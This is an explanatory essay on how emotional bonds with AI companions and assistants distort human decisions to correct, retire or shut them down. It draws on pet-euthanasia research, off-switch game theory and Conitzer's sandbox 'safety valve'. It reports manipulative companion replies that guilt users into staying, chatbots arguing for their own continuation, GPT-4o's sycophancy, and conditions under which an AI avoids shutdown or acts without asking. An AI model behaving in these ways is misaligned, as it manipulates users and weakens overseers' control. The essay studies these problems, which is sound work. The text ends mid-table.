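# How Attachment to AI Systems Affects Decisions to Correct, Retire or Shut Them Down

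## Why a bond with an AI matters when someone must decide to stop it

People form lasting emotional bonds with AI systems that they talk to, build or work beside, and someone eventually has to decide whether to change, withdraw or switch off such a system. The person deciding may share the bond, or may have to answer to thousands of people who do. Psychologists, designers and AI safety researchers have begun to ask how much the bond affects the decision. Much of the most closely related evidence comes from veterinary medicine, because pet owners have long had to decide whether to euthanize animals they love.

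A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. A lawsuit alleged that the design encouraged emotional dependence without adequate safeguards, and the company later barred everyone under 18 from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed, but also record that several users described it as "absolute hell". Because a restriction can be needed and still cause grief, an overseer, meaning anyone with authority to inspect, correct, restrict or stop an AI system, has to weigh the harm against the grief. The overseer is likely to hear more about the grief, because users who are about to lose a companion know it and write in, while the people whom a restriction will protect mostly do not know that they are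 at risk.

People can feel this kind of grief and still judge well. In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. It becomes a problem when it leads to attachment bias, a change in judgment or choice that comes from the bond itself rather than from the facts or from interests that the decision-maker would defend on reflection.

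### Correction, retirement and shutdown

Correction means changing how a running system behaves, by retraining it, giving it new instructions or setting new limits. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and Boles reports that some of them took it as a romantic rejection. The companions still answered, but their manner had changed, and some users called them "lobotomized". A company can reverse a correction if it has kept the earlier version, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that resetting a companion to an earlier state erases the memories and changes it has acquired since.

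Retiring a model means withdrawing it from use. The company can reverse this as long as it keeps the weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it after protests. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that OpenAI then scheduled the model's final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

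Shutdown means stopping a running system, temporarily or permanently. In an overnight shutdown, a user loses one evening with the system. When the companion app Soulmate closed permanently, some months after the Replika change, users organised digital funerals.

Engineers and users can disagree about whether taking down an AI companion removes a feature or causes something like a death. On 15 July 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms took down the AI characters their users had built, the same day that national rules on human-like AI services came into force. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), an article whose title means "My AI lover vanished this summer", follows Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. Cheng told her AI partner to wait for her to come home, and got back a system notice that the agent no longer existed. To her, this was a death or close to it. Other users exported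 chat logs of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own machines, hoping to rebuild their partners. Cheng was among those who thought a copy with the same data and memories would not be the same companion, and she let her partner go.

Whether an ending can be undone therefore depends partly on what files are kept and partly on what the user will accept as the same companion. Believing that it can be undone also affects users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues collected about 308,000 usable posts from five Reddit communities devoted to AI relationships and studied those about a companion's loss or alteration. Users who thought the change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses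 and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes how people try to repair the relationship after a model update by writing new behavioural instructions or moving it to another AI. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken retirement recoverable, which is a strong reason to keep them, but it may also prolong hope and campaigning that would fade after a permanent ending.

### How the bond forms

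Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular other and suffers at its loss. Psychologists first described it between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to partners, pets and celebrities. A person under stress or in discomfort looks for somebody reliable. If that somebody responds well, the discomfort eases and the person returns to them the next time. Confiding deepens the bond, because a partner who knows more about the person can respond more aptly. The partner need not be human as long as its responses seem supportive, and a chatbot that answers at any hour, remembers earlier conversations and rarely criticises fits the role well.

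De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, sorts the evidence on companion apps under four established markers of attachment. Users stay close to the companion, and some leave the app open while they work. They grieve when it changes or disappears. They go to it for comfort when upset (a safe haven), and it gives them the confidence to do things elsewhere (a secure base), though De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for this last marker is the weakest. The strength of the bond varies considerably by product. Replika users in one study felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships.

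Such users seem to feel loss, and not only the annoyance of a customer whose favourite product has got worse. De Freitas and his co-workers asked Replika users to predict how they would react to losing their companion, or an app, brand, game character, voice assistant, car or pet they liked. The users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except a beloved pet, though they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. These are forecasts by people who already used the app, but behaviour after real changes points the same way. The same researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent after Replika's update and from 20 to 33 percent after ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. People who post on such forums are probably more involved than the average user, as De Freitas acknowledged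 to Boles, and the wording of a post is not a clinical assessment.

Attachment concerns what people seek for themselves, while a separate system, caregiving, moves them to protect and comfort others who seem distressed or vulnerable. Unlike celebrities and most other objects of affection, an AI companion can produce expressions of need aimed at one user, and companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to let it. An audit of five major companion platforms, cited by De Freitas, found manipulative replies on all of them when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who felt guilty when a companion appeared hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial. Knox and colleagues reprint a post by a Replika user who had realised that the companion would cease to exist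 if the account were ever deleted. The user could not work out how to provide for it and had avoided talking to it for a day.

A person who leaves such a companion gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a dependant. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work better on people with stronger attachments, but nobody has yet tested this. The distinction between receiving comfort and giving care also matters for decisions about stopping a system. An engineer or regulator who has never gone to a chatbot for comfort has no safe haven to lose, but may still hesitate when the system produces signs of distress, because the appearance of suffering is enough to prompt caregiving.

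### How researchers measure it

The standard measure of attachment to pets is the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale. Owners give one of four answers to each of 23 statements, and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 69. Eleven statements cover general attachment ("My pet knows when I'm feeling bad"), seven cover the pet as a substitute for people ("My pet means more to me than any of my friends") and five cover animal rights and welfare ("Pets deserve as much respect as humans do"). Lund, Corr and colleagues (2025), in *The development of a brief version of the Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale*, found 175 papers that had used the scale, 13 of them on how owners viewed or used veterinary services.

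They also asked 54 specialists in human–animal interaction to judge the items. For five of the 23 items, including "I am not very attached to my pet", more than a fifth of the specialists thought the statement was unsuitable or measured some other kind of attachment. Lund and colleagues then cut the scale to seven items, using data from 2,037 dog and cat owners in Austria, Denmark and Britain. The short form correlates with the long one at 0.95, so researchers lose little by using it. It still poses a problem for studying attachment bias, because it keeps the statement about respect, which expresses a moral opinion that a person could hold about animals in general without being close to any of them. If high scorers turn out to be slower to end an animal's life, some of the difference may come from their moral views rather than their attachment.

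For AI there are several competing scales. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, built theirs from interviews with 52 people who had emotional relationships with chatbots and then tested it on 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items, which users rate from 1 to 5, fall into four groups:

| Group | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Emotional realism | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." |
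| Separation anxiety | Heartbreak if a system update left the AI unable to recognise the user |
| Emotional investment | "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it." |
| Romantic intimacy | "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI." |

People who regarded the AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, and people who regarded it as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17, so the scale separates the groups it should. The respondents were young (23 on average), mostly undergraduates, and reported on themselves. The emotional investment group of items combines comforting the AI with confiding in it, although De Freitas wants researchers to distinguish giving care from seeking it. Neither the pet scale nor this one has an item on what the respondent would do if somebody had to end the animal's life or switch the AI off. A high score shows a strong bond, but researchers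 need separate evidence of how that bond affects a decision.

### The empathic shutdown problem

AI safety researchers have worried for years about whether an advanced system would let people turn it off. A system with a goal might resist, since it cannot reach the goal once it has been turned off. Knox and colleagues ask instead whether people who feel for an AI companion will be willing to shut it down, even if they believe it is dangerous. They call this the "empathic shutdown problem". They count any AI system that gives a person company as a companion, whatever its designers intended, so an office assistant could qualify.

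Even if engineers solved the older problem by building a system that never resists being switched off, its users or makers might still decline to switch it off. Knox and colleagues compare this to families shielding relatives who have committed crimes. They also describe a less dramatic version, in which no single AI companion is very harmful (each might be only moderately addictive), but people's reluctance to switch them off adds up to substantial harm across a society.

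Their definition covers only people who already believe the system is dangerous and then fail to act. A bond could also keep someone from forming that belief at all, and that person would feel no conflict between judgment and affection. The definition also leaves open who has the power to shut the system down. A user can delete an account but cannot retire a model, so attached users who don't work at the company matter mostly through the pressure they put on it.

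The paper is a self-described conceptual article. It offers hypotheses about causes and harms, illustrated with news reports, other researchers' experiments and science fiction, but tests none of its proposed links. It does not assume that protective feelings are always misplaced, since some AI systems might one day deserve protection. The empathic shutdown problem has been clearly stated, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

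### Why pets, and where the comparison breaks

An owner deciding whether to end the life of a sick dog is in a position much like the one Knox and colleagues describe. The dog depends on the owner and cannot decide for itself. Because the owner loves the dog, they know it best but are also the least able to judge its situation with detachment. A vet advises, with knowledge the owner lacks and usually without the bond. Ending the dog's life too early cannot be undone, while waiting too long means more suffering. The comparison holds reasonably well if an AI system takes the dog's place, an overseer the owner's and a safety evaluator the vet's. The feelings also seem similar. When De Freitas and his co-workers asked Replika users how much they would mourn various non-human losses, the loss of a pet was the only one users expected to mourn more than the loss of their AI companion. De Freitas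 describes both pets and AI companions as responsive, available, non-judgmental and likely to elicit care.

The pet comparison is much weaker on who has authority. A pet usually lives in one household, and the people who love it also decide what happens to it. Character.AI has about 20 million users a month, most of whom will never meet the staff who control its models. Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that the user, AI and provider form a triad in which the provider controls what the AI is. Findings about pet owners therefore apply most directly to attached people inside a company, and only indirectly to the users outside it.

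Dogs age and fall ill, and their owners then have to decide whether to euthanize them. Software does not wear out in that way, and Knox and colleagues count the absence of a natural endpoint among the harmful traits of AI companions, because users never reach a point where they have to stop. A company that stops a model can store the weights and restart it later, whereas euthanasia is irreversible. In principle, this should make the decision easier than euthanasia, because a mistake would do less harm.

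A chatbot can argue for its own continued use, which an animal cannot do. Vets and owners have to judge an animal's state from its appetite, gait and behaviour. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, reports a workshop with thirteen researchers, one of whom remarked that "The AI can argue for you to keep using it." This is one participant's observation, but chatbots can clearly make such arguments, and commercial training may make them more likely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), explains why fluent language is so persuasive here. Until recently only people produced it, so readers infer a mind behind it even when they know a program wrote it. The paper calls this effect linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

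Danger to others has the largest effect on the decision. Most euthanasia decisions depend on the animal's own suffering, so an owner's love can be a reason to end its life as well as a reason not to. The usual reason to stop an AI system is harm to people, and stopping it does the system no evident good, so affection for it will tend to weigh only against stopping it. The closest veterinary parallel is probably a healthy dog that bites, where the owner must weigh the dog's life against the safety of a neighbour's child. But a dog can hurt only those within its reach, while a model can run in millions of conversations at once.

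Whether AI systems have interests is an open question, and a model may have no welfare at all. Freire and colleagues separate agency, such as planning and communicating, from experience, such as pain and pleasure, and note that a system's competence does not show that it feels anything. There is no serious doubt that dogs feel pain, and a vet can examine a dog, treat its pain and tell the owner whether the treatment worked. An overseer who feels sorry for a chatbot cannot have it examined in this way.

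## How attachment raises the level of risk at which people act

An overseer deciding whether to stop an AI system has to weigh a harm that may never happen against a cost that certainly will. Let p be the chance that the system does serious harm if it stays on, H the size of that harm, and L the legitimate cost of stopping it, which includes lost work, interrupted services and the grief of users. Leaving the system on costs p × H on average and stopping it costs L, so the overseer should stop it once p is higher than L/H. (This assumes that stopping the system does prevent the harm.)

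A bond can distort this calculation in two ways. It can make stopping feel worse than it is, which adds a felt loss A to the real loss L, so the overseer waits until p passes (L + A)/H. It can also shrink the perceived odds of harm by a factor k. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its errors. This is some evidence for an effect of this kind, though a favourable attitude is weaker than a bond.

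A high value of A is enough to produce the empathic shutdown problem, and a low value of k can keep the overseer from seeing the danger at all.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would be 100 and the legitimate loss from stopping the system would be 10, measured in the same units. The overseer should act once the risk of harm reaches 10%. If attachment adds a felt loss of 15, the threshold rises to 25%.

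Suppose the bond also halves the perceived odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When the overseer sees a risk of 25%, or odds of one to three, the true odds are two to three, which is a risk of 40%. If the true risk starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points a month, the overseer acts six months late.

| What the bond does | True risk at which the overseer acts | Delay |
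|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | None |
| Halves the perceived odds | 18% | About 1.6 months |
| Adds a felt cost of 15 | 25% | 3 months |
| Both | 40% | 6 months |

Together, the two distortions delay action by more than the sum of their separate effects. By the time the overseer acts, leaving the system on has an expected loss of 40, four times the loss from stopping it. Correcting only the overseer's view of the risk would lower the threshold to 25%, which is still much too high.

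The same bond has different effects depending on how bad the harm would be. If H is 10,000, a felt cost of 15 raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.25%, so the overseer accepts two and a half times as much risk of a catastrophe. If H is only 20, the same felt cost raises the threshold from the proper 50% to 125%, so the overseer would leave the system on even if the harm were certain. Bonds are therefore most likely to block action completely when the harm is modest, as with the moderately addictive companions that worry Knox and colleagues.

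The example also holds A fixed, which is probably too optimistic. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, argues that people lose their critical distance from a system as they use it, and reports that habitual use predicted deepening attachment over time among 234 university students in Singapore. If A grew by five a month in the example, the threshold would rise as fast as the risk, and the overseer would never act.

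### The off-switch game with an attached human

The threshold model treats the system as something that a person simply turns off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of whether a machine would let this happen. In it, a robot's goal is to benefit a particular human, but it is unsure how much an act it is considering would benefit her. It can act without giving her the chance to stop it, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the act and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

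A rational human allows the act when it is good for her and presses the switch when it is bad, so a robot that waits gets the benefit of every good act and avoids the harm of every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be good or bad. The result requires only that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that the human's decisions are informative, so the robot doesn't need built-in obedience.

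A hypothetical example shows how attachment changes this result. The AI's action has a 1/2 chance of being worth +10, a 1/4 chance of being worth −4 and a 1/4 chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth −1 on average (5 − 1 − 5). Deferring to a rational human is worth 5 on average, because she blocks the action in both harmful cases.

If the human is attached to the robot, switching it off feels to her like a loss of b, which is the felt cost A in the game's units. She will then permit any act worth more than −b. If b is 5, she allows the −4 act but still blocks the −20 one, and deferring is worth 4. If b is 25, she blocks nothing, so deferring is worth −1, the same as not asking her, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

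With b at 5, the robot has almost as much reason to keep the off switch as before, even though the human now allows one of the two harmful acts. A designer who checked only whether the robot still deferred would find nothing wrong. With b at 25, a robot that knew about the bond would switch itself off, but one that assumed the human was rational would still put the value of asking at 5 and keep proposing acts that leave her worse off on average.

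Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a machine can lose its incentive to obey shutdown commands if programmers make a mistake in its model of human values. If the human is attached to the machine, a mistaken model can do harm even when the machine obeys, because it waits for the human's decision and the human always lets it proceed.

### What happens when the human makes mistakes

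The published work on error-prone humans deals mostly with random error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mainly when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to defer then depends on how unsure it is and how reliably the human chooses what is good for her. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler has no idea what the car should do. In general, a confident robot with an unreliable human will go ahead if it expects the act to be good and switch itself off if it expects the act to be bad.

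Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result with a machine that learns what a person wants from her past choices. When she is prone to error, the machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. In 1,000 simulations, a version that used only its single best guess about her preferences never deferred to her.

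Even a small chance that a person's answer is misleading may give an AI reason to act without asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth mentions that an answer might mislead because of lying or self-deception, and self-deception is a fair description of some attached people.

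Neth's Alice, however, errs in both directions, and nearly all the damage comes from turning down hotels she would have liked. At an error rate of 1%, mistaken refusals reduce the value of asking her by about 0.4 and mistaken approvals by about 0.005. An attached overseer errs only by approving what should be refused. Even if Alice approved every bad booking, asking her would still be worth 40, the same as not asking.

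An overseer who is too lenient never gives the AI a reason to get around its off switch as long as asking her carries no penalty, but she can remove its reason to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a version in which asking carries a penalty and the human chooses whether to oversee at all. The AI never asks in cases where the human would not have overseen it anyway. An attached overseer who always says yes is in much the same position, since consulting her takes time and doesn't change the decision.

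*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) best fits an attached human, because it covers the case of a human who is reliable about good acts but unreliable about harmful ones. With the values used above (+10, −4 and −20) and a human who never blocks a good act, deferring to her is better than self-shutdown until she lets through more than five in six of the harmful acts. This assumes that she is as likely to excuse a severe harm as a mild one. If the bond leads her to excuse only mild harms, deferring remains better even when she lets through a larger share of the harmful acts.

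One possible response is to let the machine correct for the human's bias. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot acting on its own estimate of what she wants can serve her better than one that follows every order. Neth objects that everything then depends on the machine's starting assumptions about people, and the off-switch game was supposed to protect against mistakes in exactly those assumptions. The objection seems right for a machine that overrides an order to stop. It is weaker against a machine that stops when its overseer would have let it continue, because that mistake loses some useful work but leaves people in control.

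Removing the bond would not restore the original guarantee either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that when the AI knows things the human does not, the best strategy is sometimes for the AI to avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

### Conitzer's shutdown safety valve

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has looked for a way to depend less on the human's decision. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), he notes that letting people switch off a dangerous AI works well only if they can judge when it should stop and will act on that judgment. Neither is certain, and people "may be tempted to continue reaping the benefits" of the system. Both problems appear in the threshold model, where a low k impairs people's judgment and a large A keeps them from acting on it.

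Conitzer proposes giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work, which it pursues if it cannot achieve the first. Developers put it inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. They make the inner one weak enough that any ability dangerous enough to worry them would also let the AI break out. The shutdown button sits between the inner sandbox and the outer one, which is as strong as they can make it. An AI that becomes too capable breaks out, presses the button and stops, without anyone having to notice the danger or decide to shut it down.

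Conitzer then sets out what would have to be true for this to work. For every dangerous level of ability there must be a lower level for which four conditions hold:

1. An AI at the lower level or above is able to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers at some point try an AI between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI does break out immediately and press the button.
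4. Developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds an AI at the dangerous level. Conitzer calls them "rather strong" and offers them mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof.

Attachment matters most for the fourth condition. The safety valve can stop a system without anyone's consent, but people still decide whether to restart it. Conitzer worries that they will turn the AI back on with a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until it no longer shuts itself down, which would defeat the purpose of the valve. A team that misses the system has an extra reason to restart it, and the threshold model applies to restarting as much as to stopping. With H at 100, L at 10 and A at 15, a team that believes the remaining risk is 20% will switch the system back on, although the system should stay off.

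Kim calls the ability to keep a system off "reactivation resistance" and argues that safety research has neglected it. Kim also gives a different list of Conitzer's conditions, taken from a talk in Paris. That list includes an operator who remains rational and a rule that restarting requires deliberate human judgment. Neither is among the four conditions in Conitzer's paper, but developers would need something like both to meet the fourth.

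Conitzer raises another difficulty, unrelated to affection. A very capable AI might fail to break out for years, while people come to depend on it, and then one day succeed. Losing it would by then do real harm, perhaps enormous harm, so an overseer would be sensible to hesitate to build such a system without a replacement ready.

### Which losses should count

Users' grief still matters when A is treated as a distortion. Users lose something when a companion goes, and an overseer who leaves that loss out of L will get L wrong. Knox and colleagues list depression and anxiety among the possible effects of closing a companion product, along with the money and time that people spend trying to move their companion elsewhere. They also suggest that if the companion had become part of someone's treatment or support, losing it suddenly could make a managed condition worse or contribute to a suicide.

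Shutting down an AI can also harm people who have no attachment to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI may support essential services, and that the usual case for an off switch depends on people being able to interrupt a system without creating a greater hazard.

A late decision therefore does not prove bias. If stopping the system would really cause a loss of 25, it is correct to wait until the risk reaches 25%. An engineer who has never used the system might mistake other people's losses for sentimentality, estimate the loss at only 10, and so stop the system too early.

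To separate L from A, an overseer can ask whether they would defend the same weight if the bond were someone else's. Suppose a manager assigns a weight of 25 against retiring her team's assistant, but only 10 against retiring another team's assistant, which she has never used. The other assistant has as many users, the same work to hand over and colleagues just as fond of it. She may have a good reason for the difference of 15. For example, she may know that her own assistant holds records that nobody has copied, which others can check. If her only reason is that the assistant is hers, the difference is A.

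Her own sadness still counts in L, with the same weight as anyone else's, and so do any interests the AI may have. If the AI's possible suffering is a reason to hesitate, so is the possible suffering of a similar system that nobody loves. An overseer who worries about the welfare of only the AI they talk to every day is probably responding to their attachment to it.

Another useful check is whether the overseer's reluctance shrinks when the loss does. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the reaction when OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o, recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement schedules and a short period in which the old and new models run side by side. Measures like these reduce L, so they should lower the risk at which the overseer acts. If they cut L from 10 to 5 in the worked example, the right threshold falls from 10% to 5%. An overseer who asked for a transition plan, got one,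 and is no readier to stop the system than before was probably not worried about the transition. The plan also has to suit the danger, because keeping the old model running for another month prolongs any risk it poses.

Asking about someone else's bond exposes partiality towards one system, but it misses other errors. A person who is lenient towards all AI systems, or contemptuous of everyone who gets attached to one, will answer consistently and still have L wrong. Asking also does not correct errors in k. The manager could weigh every loss fairly and still act too late because she thinks the system is safer than it is.

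## How a bond changes what the overseer notices

An overseer who underestimates the odds of harm (a low k in the threshold model) may already have the evidence. Flat-faced dogs such as pugs and bulldogs are prone to an airway obstruction. James Serpell's *How happy is your pet?* (2019) cites a survey in which Packer and colleagues asked the owners of 285 dogs whether their dog had breathing problems. Among the owners of dogs with the obstruction, 58% said no. The researchers had diagnosed it partly from the owners' own reports of noisy and difficult breathing, so many of these owners had apparently noticed the symptoms without considering them a problem.

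A sign of trouble can change an overseer's decision only if the overseer comes across it, sees that something has changed, interprets it correctly and accepts that it points to a fault. A bond with the system can interfere at any of these steps. Hope, habit and self-interest can too, and few studies separate their effects from those of the bond.

### From a sign to a judgment

Carers see a great deal, but only in their own interactions. A dog's owner watches it climb the stairs and sleep, which a vet rarely does. A companion user may have exchanged thousands of messages with the same character, but she knows only how the system treats her. A model that is patient with her may be encouraging a delusion in someone else's conversation, and she could not tell from her own chats. Long experience can therefore make her confident about the whole system when she has seen very little of it.

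Slow change is easy to miss when people compare each version of an assistant only with the previous one. Suppose a reviewer scores how flattering an assistant is from 0 to 100, and raises an alarm if a version scores at least five points higher than the one before. If each update adds three points, ten updates add 30 points without an alarm. A reviewer who compared every version with the original would raise the alarm at the second update.

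Serpell illustrates this kind of drift with English bulldogs from 1859, 1889, 1903 and 2013, whose features became more exaggerated over time. AI models have drifted too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour towards users, such as expressing emotion or claiming personal experiences. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a 1-to-10 scale. Neither example proves that anyone failed to notice the change, but someone who switched to a new model every few months could easily have got used to it.

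People can misread even an obvious sign. In experiments that Serpell cites, dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had misbehaved. Yet many owners who come home to a raided bin think their dog's look shows guilt. Bradshaw and Casey (2023), in *Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism as influences in the quality of life*, warn that punishing a dog for its supposed guilt may harm its welfare, and that people who see their pets as almost human are likely to misjudge how well the pets are doing.

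### Serpell's argument about pet owners

Serpell attributes both the bond and the misjudgment to people crediting pets with human-like feelings. This makes people feel close to their pets, and that closeness makes pets comforting. Large eyes, flat faces and short limbs remind people of infants and prompt them to give care, which they find rewarding. Illness and fear can also prompt care, because a sick or frightened animal needs its owner more. Many people are therefore drawn to animals with poor health, and selective breeding has exaggerated some of the traits responsible.

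An owner who admits that such a dog is suffering must also admit that the suffering comes with the traits they love. Serpell thinks people who eat or farm animals can avoid similar discomfort by telling themselves that the animals have little inner life. Pet owners can't do this without spoiling the relationship, so they deny the problem, play it down or call it normal for the breed.

Much of his evidence shows that people love unhealthy animals, but not that love misleads them. In a Danish survey, owners of Chihuahuas, French bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels were more attached to their dogs than owners of the healthier Cairn terrier. Former breeding dogs from puppy mills were five to seven times more likely than ordinary pets to show fear of strangers, other dogs and everyday things. Yet in surveys of people who had adopted dogs from puppy mills and similarly bad situations, between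 86% and 98% said they were extremely satisfied. These owners could have known that their dogs were frightened and still been glad to have them.

A behaviour questionnaire that Serpell's university has run since 2005 comes closer to showing an error. In more than 50,000 completed assessments, between 14% and 18% of owners reported moderate to extreme fear in their dogs in at least one kind of situation. Many of these owners also said their dogs had only minor behaviour problems or none. Like the owners of the flat-faced dogs, they reported the sign but discounted it.

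Serpell's family took in a kitten, Henry, with a brain condition that made him fall over every few steps, and they considered euthanasia. They kept him because he did not seem to be suffering much, which Serpell calls a subjective impression. Henry became one of the most rewarding cats they had ever had, and the idea of ending his life came to seem callous. Some friends and neighbours thought it cruel to keep him alive, and Serpell does not claim to know that they were wrong.

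He doubts that experts can settle such disagreements from a neutral position. Many vets and animal welfare scientists, probably most, have owned pets and been strongly attached to them, and he asks whether they can get enough psychological distance to judge objectively. He offers no experiment showing that vets with pets judge worse than vets without them. *Ethical Challenges Posed by Advanced Veterinary Care in Companion Animal Veterinary Practice* (Quain, Ward and Mullan, 2021) repeats his doubt and adds that owners and clinicians may misjudge an outcome because they have invested emotion, money or technical skill in it. A surgeon could therefore be biased about an operation without any affection for the animal.

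Serpell's own paper gives a good reason not to attribute every overlooked problem to attachment. Dairy farm managers consistently underestimated how many of their cows were lame, presumably because admitting the true number would have troubled them and cost them money. Few of them can have been as attached to each cow as an owner is to a dog. Serpell also concedes that his theory does not explain why some breeds have not developed exaggerated features, or why many owners prefer ordinary, healthy animals.

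### The caregiver placebo effect

An animal does not know it is in a drug trial, so it should not feel better merely because it expects the drug to work, but the people looking after it do have expectations. SkeptVet's *Misleading Caregiver Placebo Effects Occur with Cats as well as Dogs* (2018), a post on a vet's blog, describes the caregiver placebo effect as owners, vets and researchers seeing what they hope and expect to see.

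Conzemius and Evans (2012), in *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis*, measured the effect in 58 dogs given only a placebo in a drug trial at several clinics. Neither the owners nor the vets knew which dogs were getting the real drug. The owners rated their dogs' lameness, and the vets rated the dogs after watching them walk and trot and feeling their joints for signs of pain. The researchers compared these ratings with readings from a force plate, a platform that measures how hard a dog presses on the ground with each leg.

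Force-plate measurements showed that 46 of the 58 dogs stayed the same over 42 days, while seven improved and five got worse by at least 5%. The average did not change. Conzemius and Evans still found a placebo effect in 39.7% of the owners' ratings. The figure for vets was 44.8% when they watched the dogs walk or trot and 43.1% when they felt the joints. The effect grew over time, so seeing more of the dog on "treatment" did not correct the mistake.

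These results are stronger evidence for an effect of hope than for an effect of attachment. The vets did not live with the dogs or stand to lose them, yet they made errors about as often as the owners. If love for the particular dog were the main cause, the owners should have done clearly worse. With 58 dogs, the gap between the owners' 39.7% and the vets' 44.8% is only three animals, so the study cannot rule out that a bond adds to the error. To find out, researchers would have to check the judgments of strongly and weakly attached owners against the same force-plate measurements.

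The force plate records only a few steps in a clinic, not how the dog sleeps or plays, so it is an incomplete measure of pain. But its readings do change when a treatment relieves pain. In a 2013 trial described in SkeptVet's *Measuring Arthritis Pain in Dogs*, dogs given an anti-inflammatory painkiller for two weeks put significantly more weight on their arthritic legs than dogs given a placebo.

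PetMD's *Placebo Effect Works on Pets Too* describes a trial in which 58 arthritic cats all received a placebo at first, to help separate the placebo effect from the drug's. Margaret Gruen, one of the researchers, says one reason owners report improvement is that giving a cat medicine every day changes how they relate to it, which can change how the cat behaves. An owner may therefore be right that the cat has become livelier but mistakenly credit the drug.

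The closest parallel in AI is a team checking whether a correction has worked. A team that has just retrained a model to be less flattering expects it to be less flattering, so they will see an ambiguous answer as progress. This would happen even if nobody on the team cared about the model. A bond could make it worse, because a successful correction would also spare them from having to retire a system they care about.

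### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. As in the case of the flat-faced dogs, users liked the trait that was the fault. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

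The company explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

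Most of the evidence available before the release favoured the update:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

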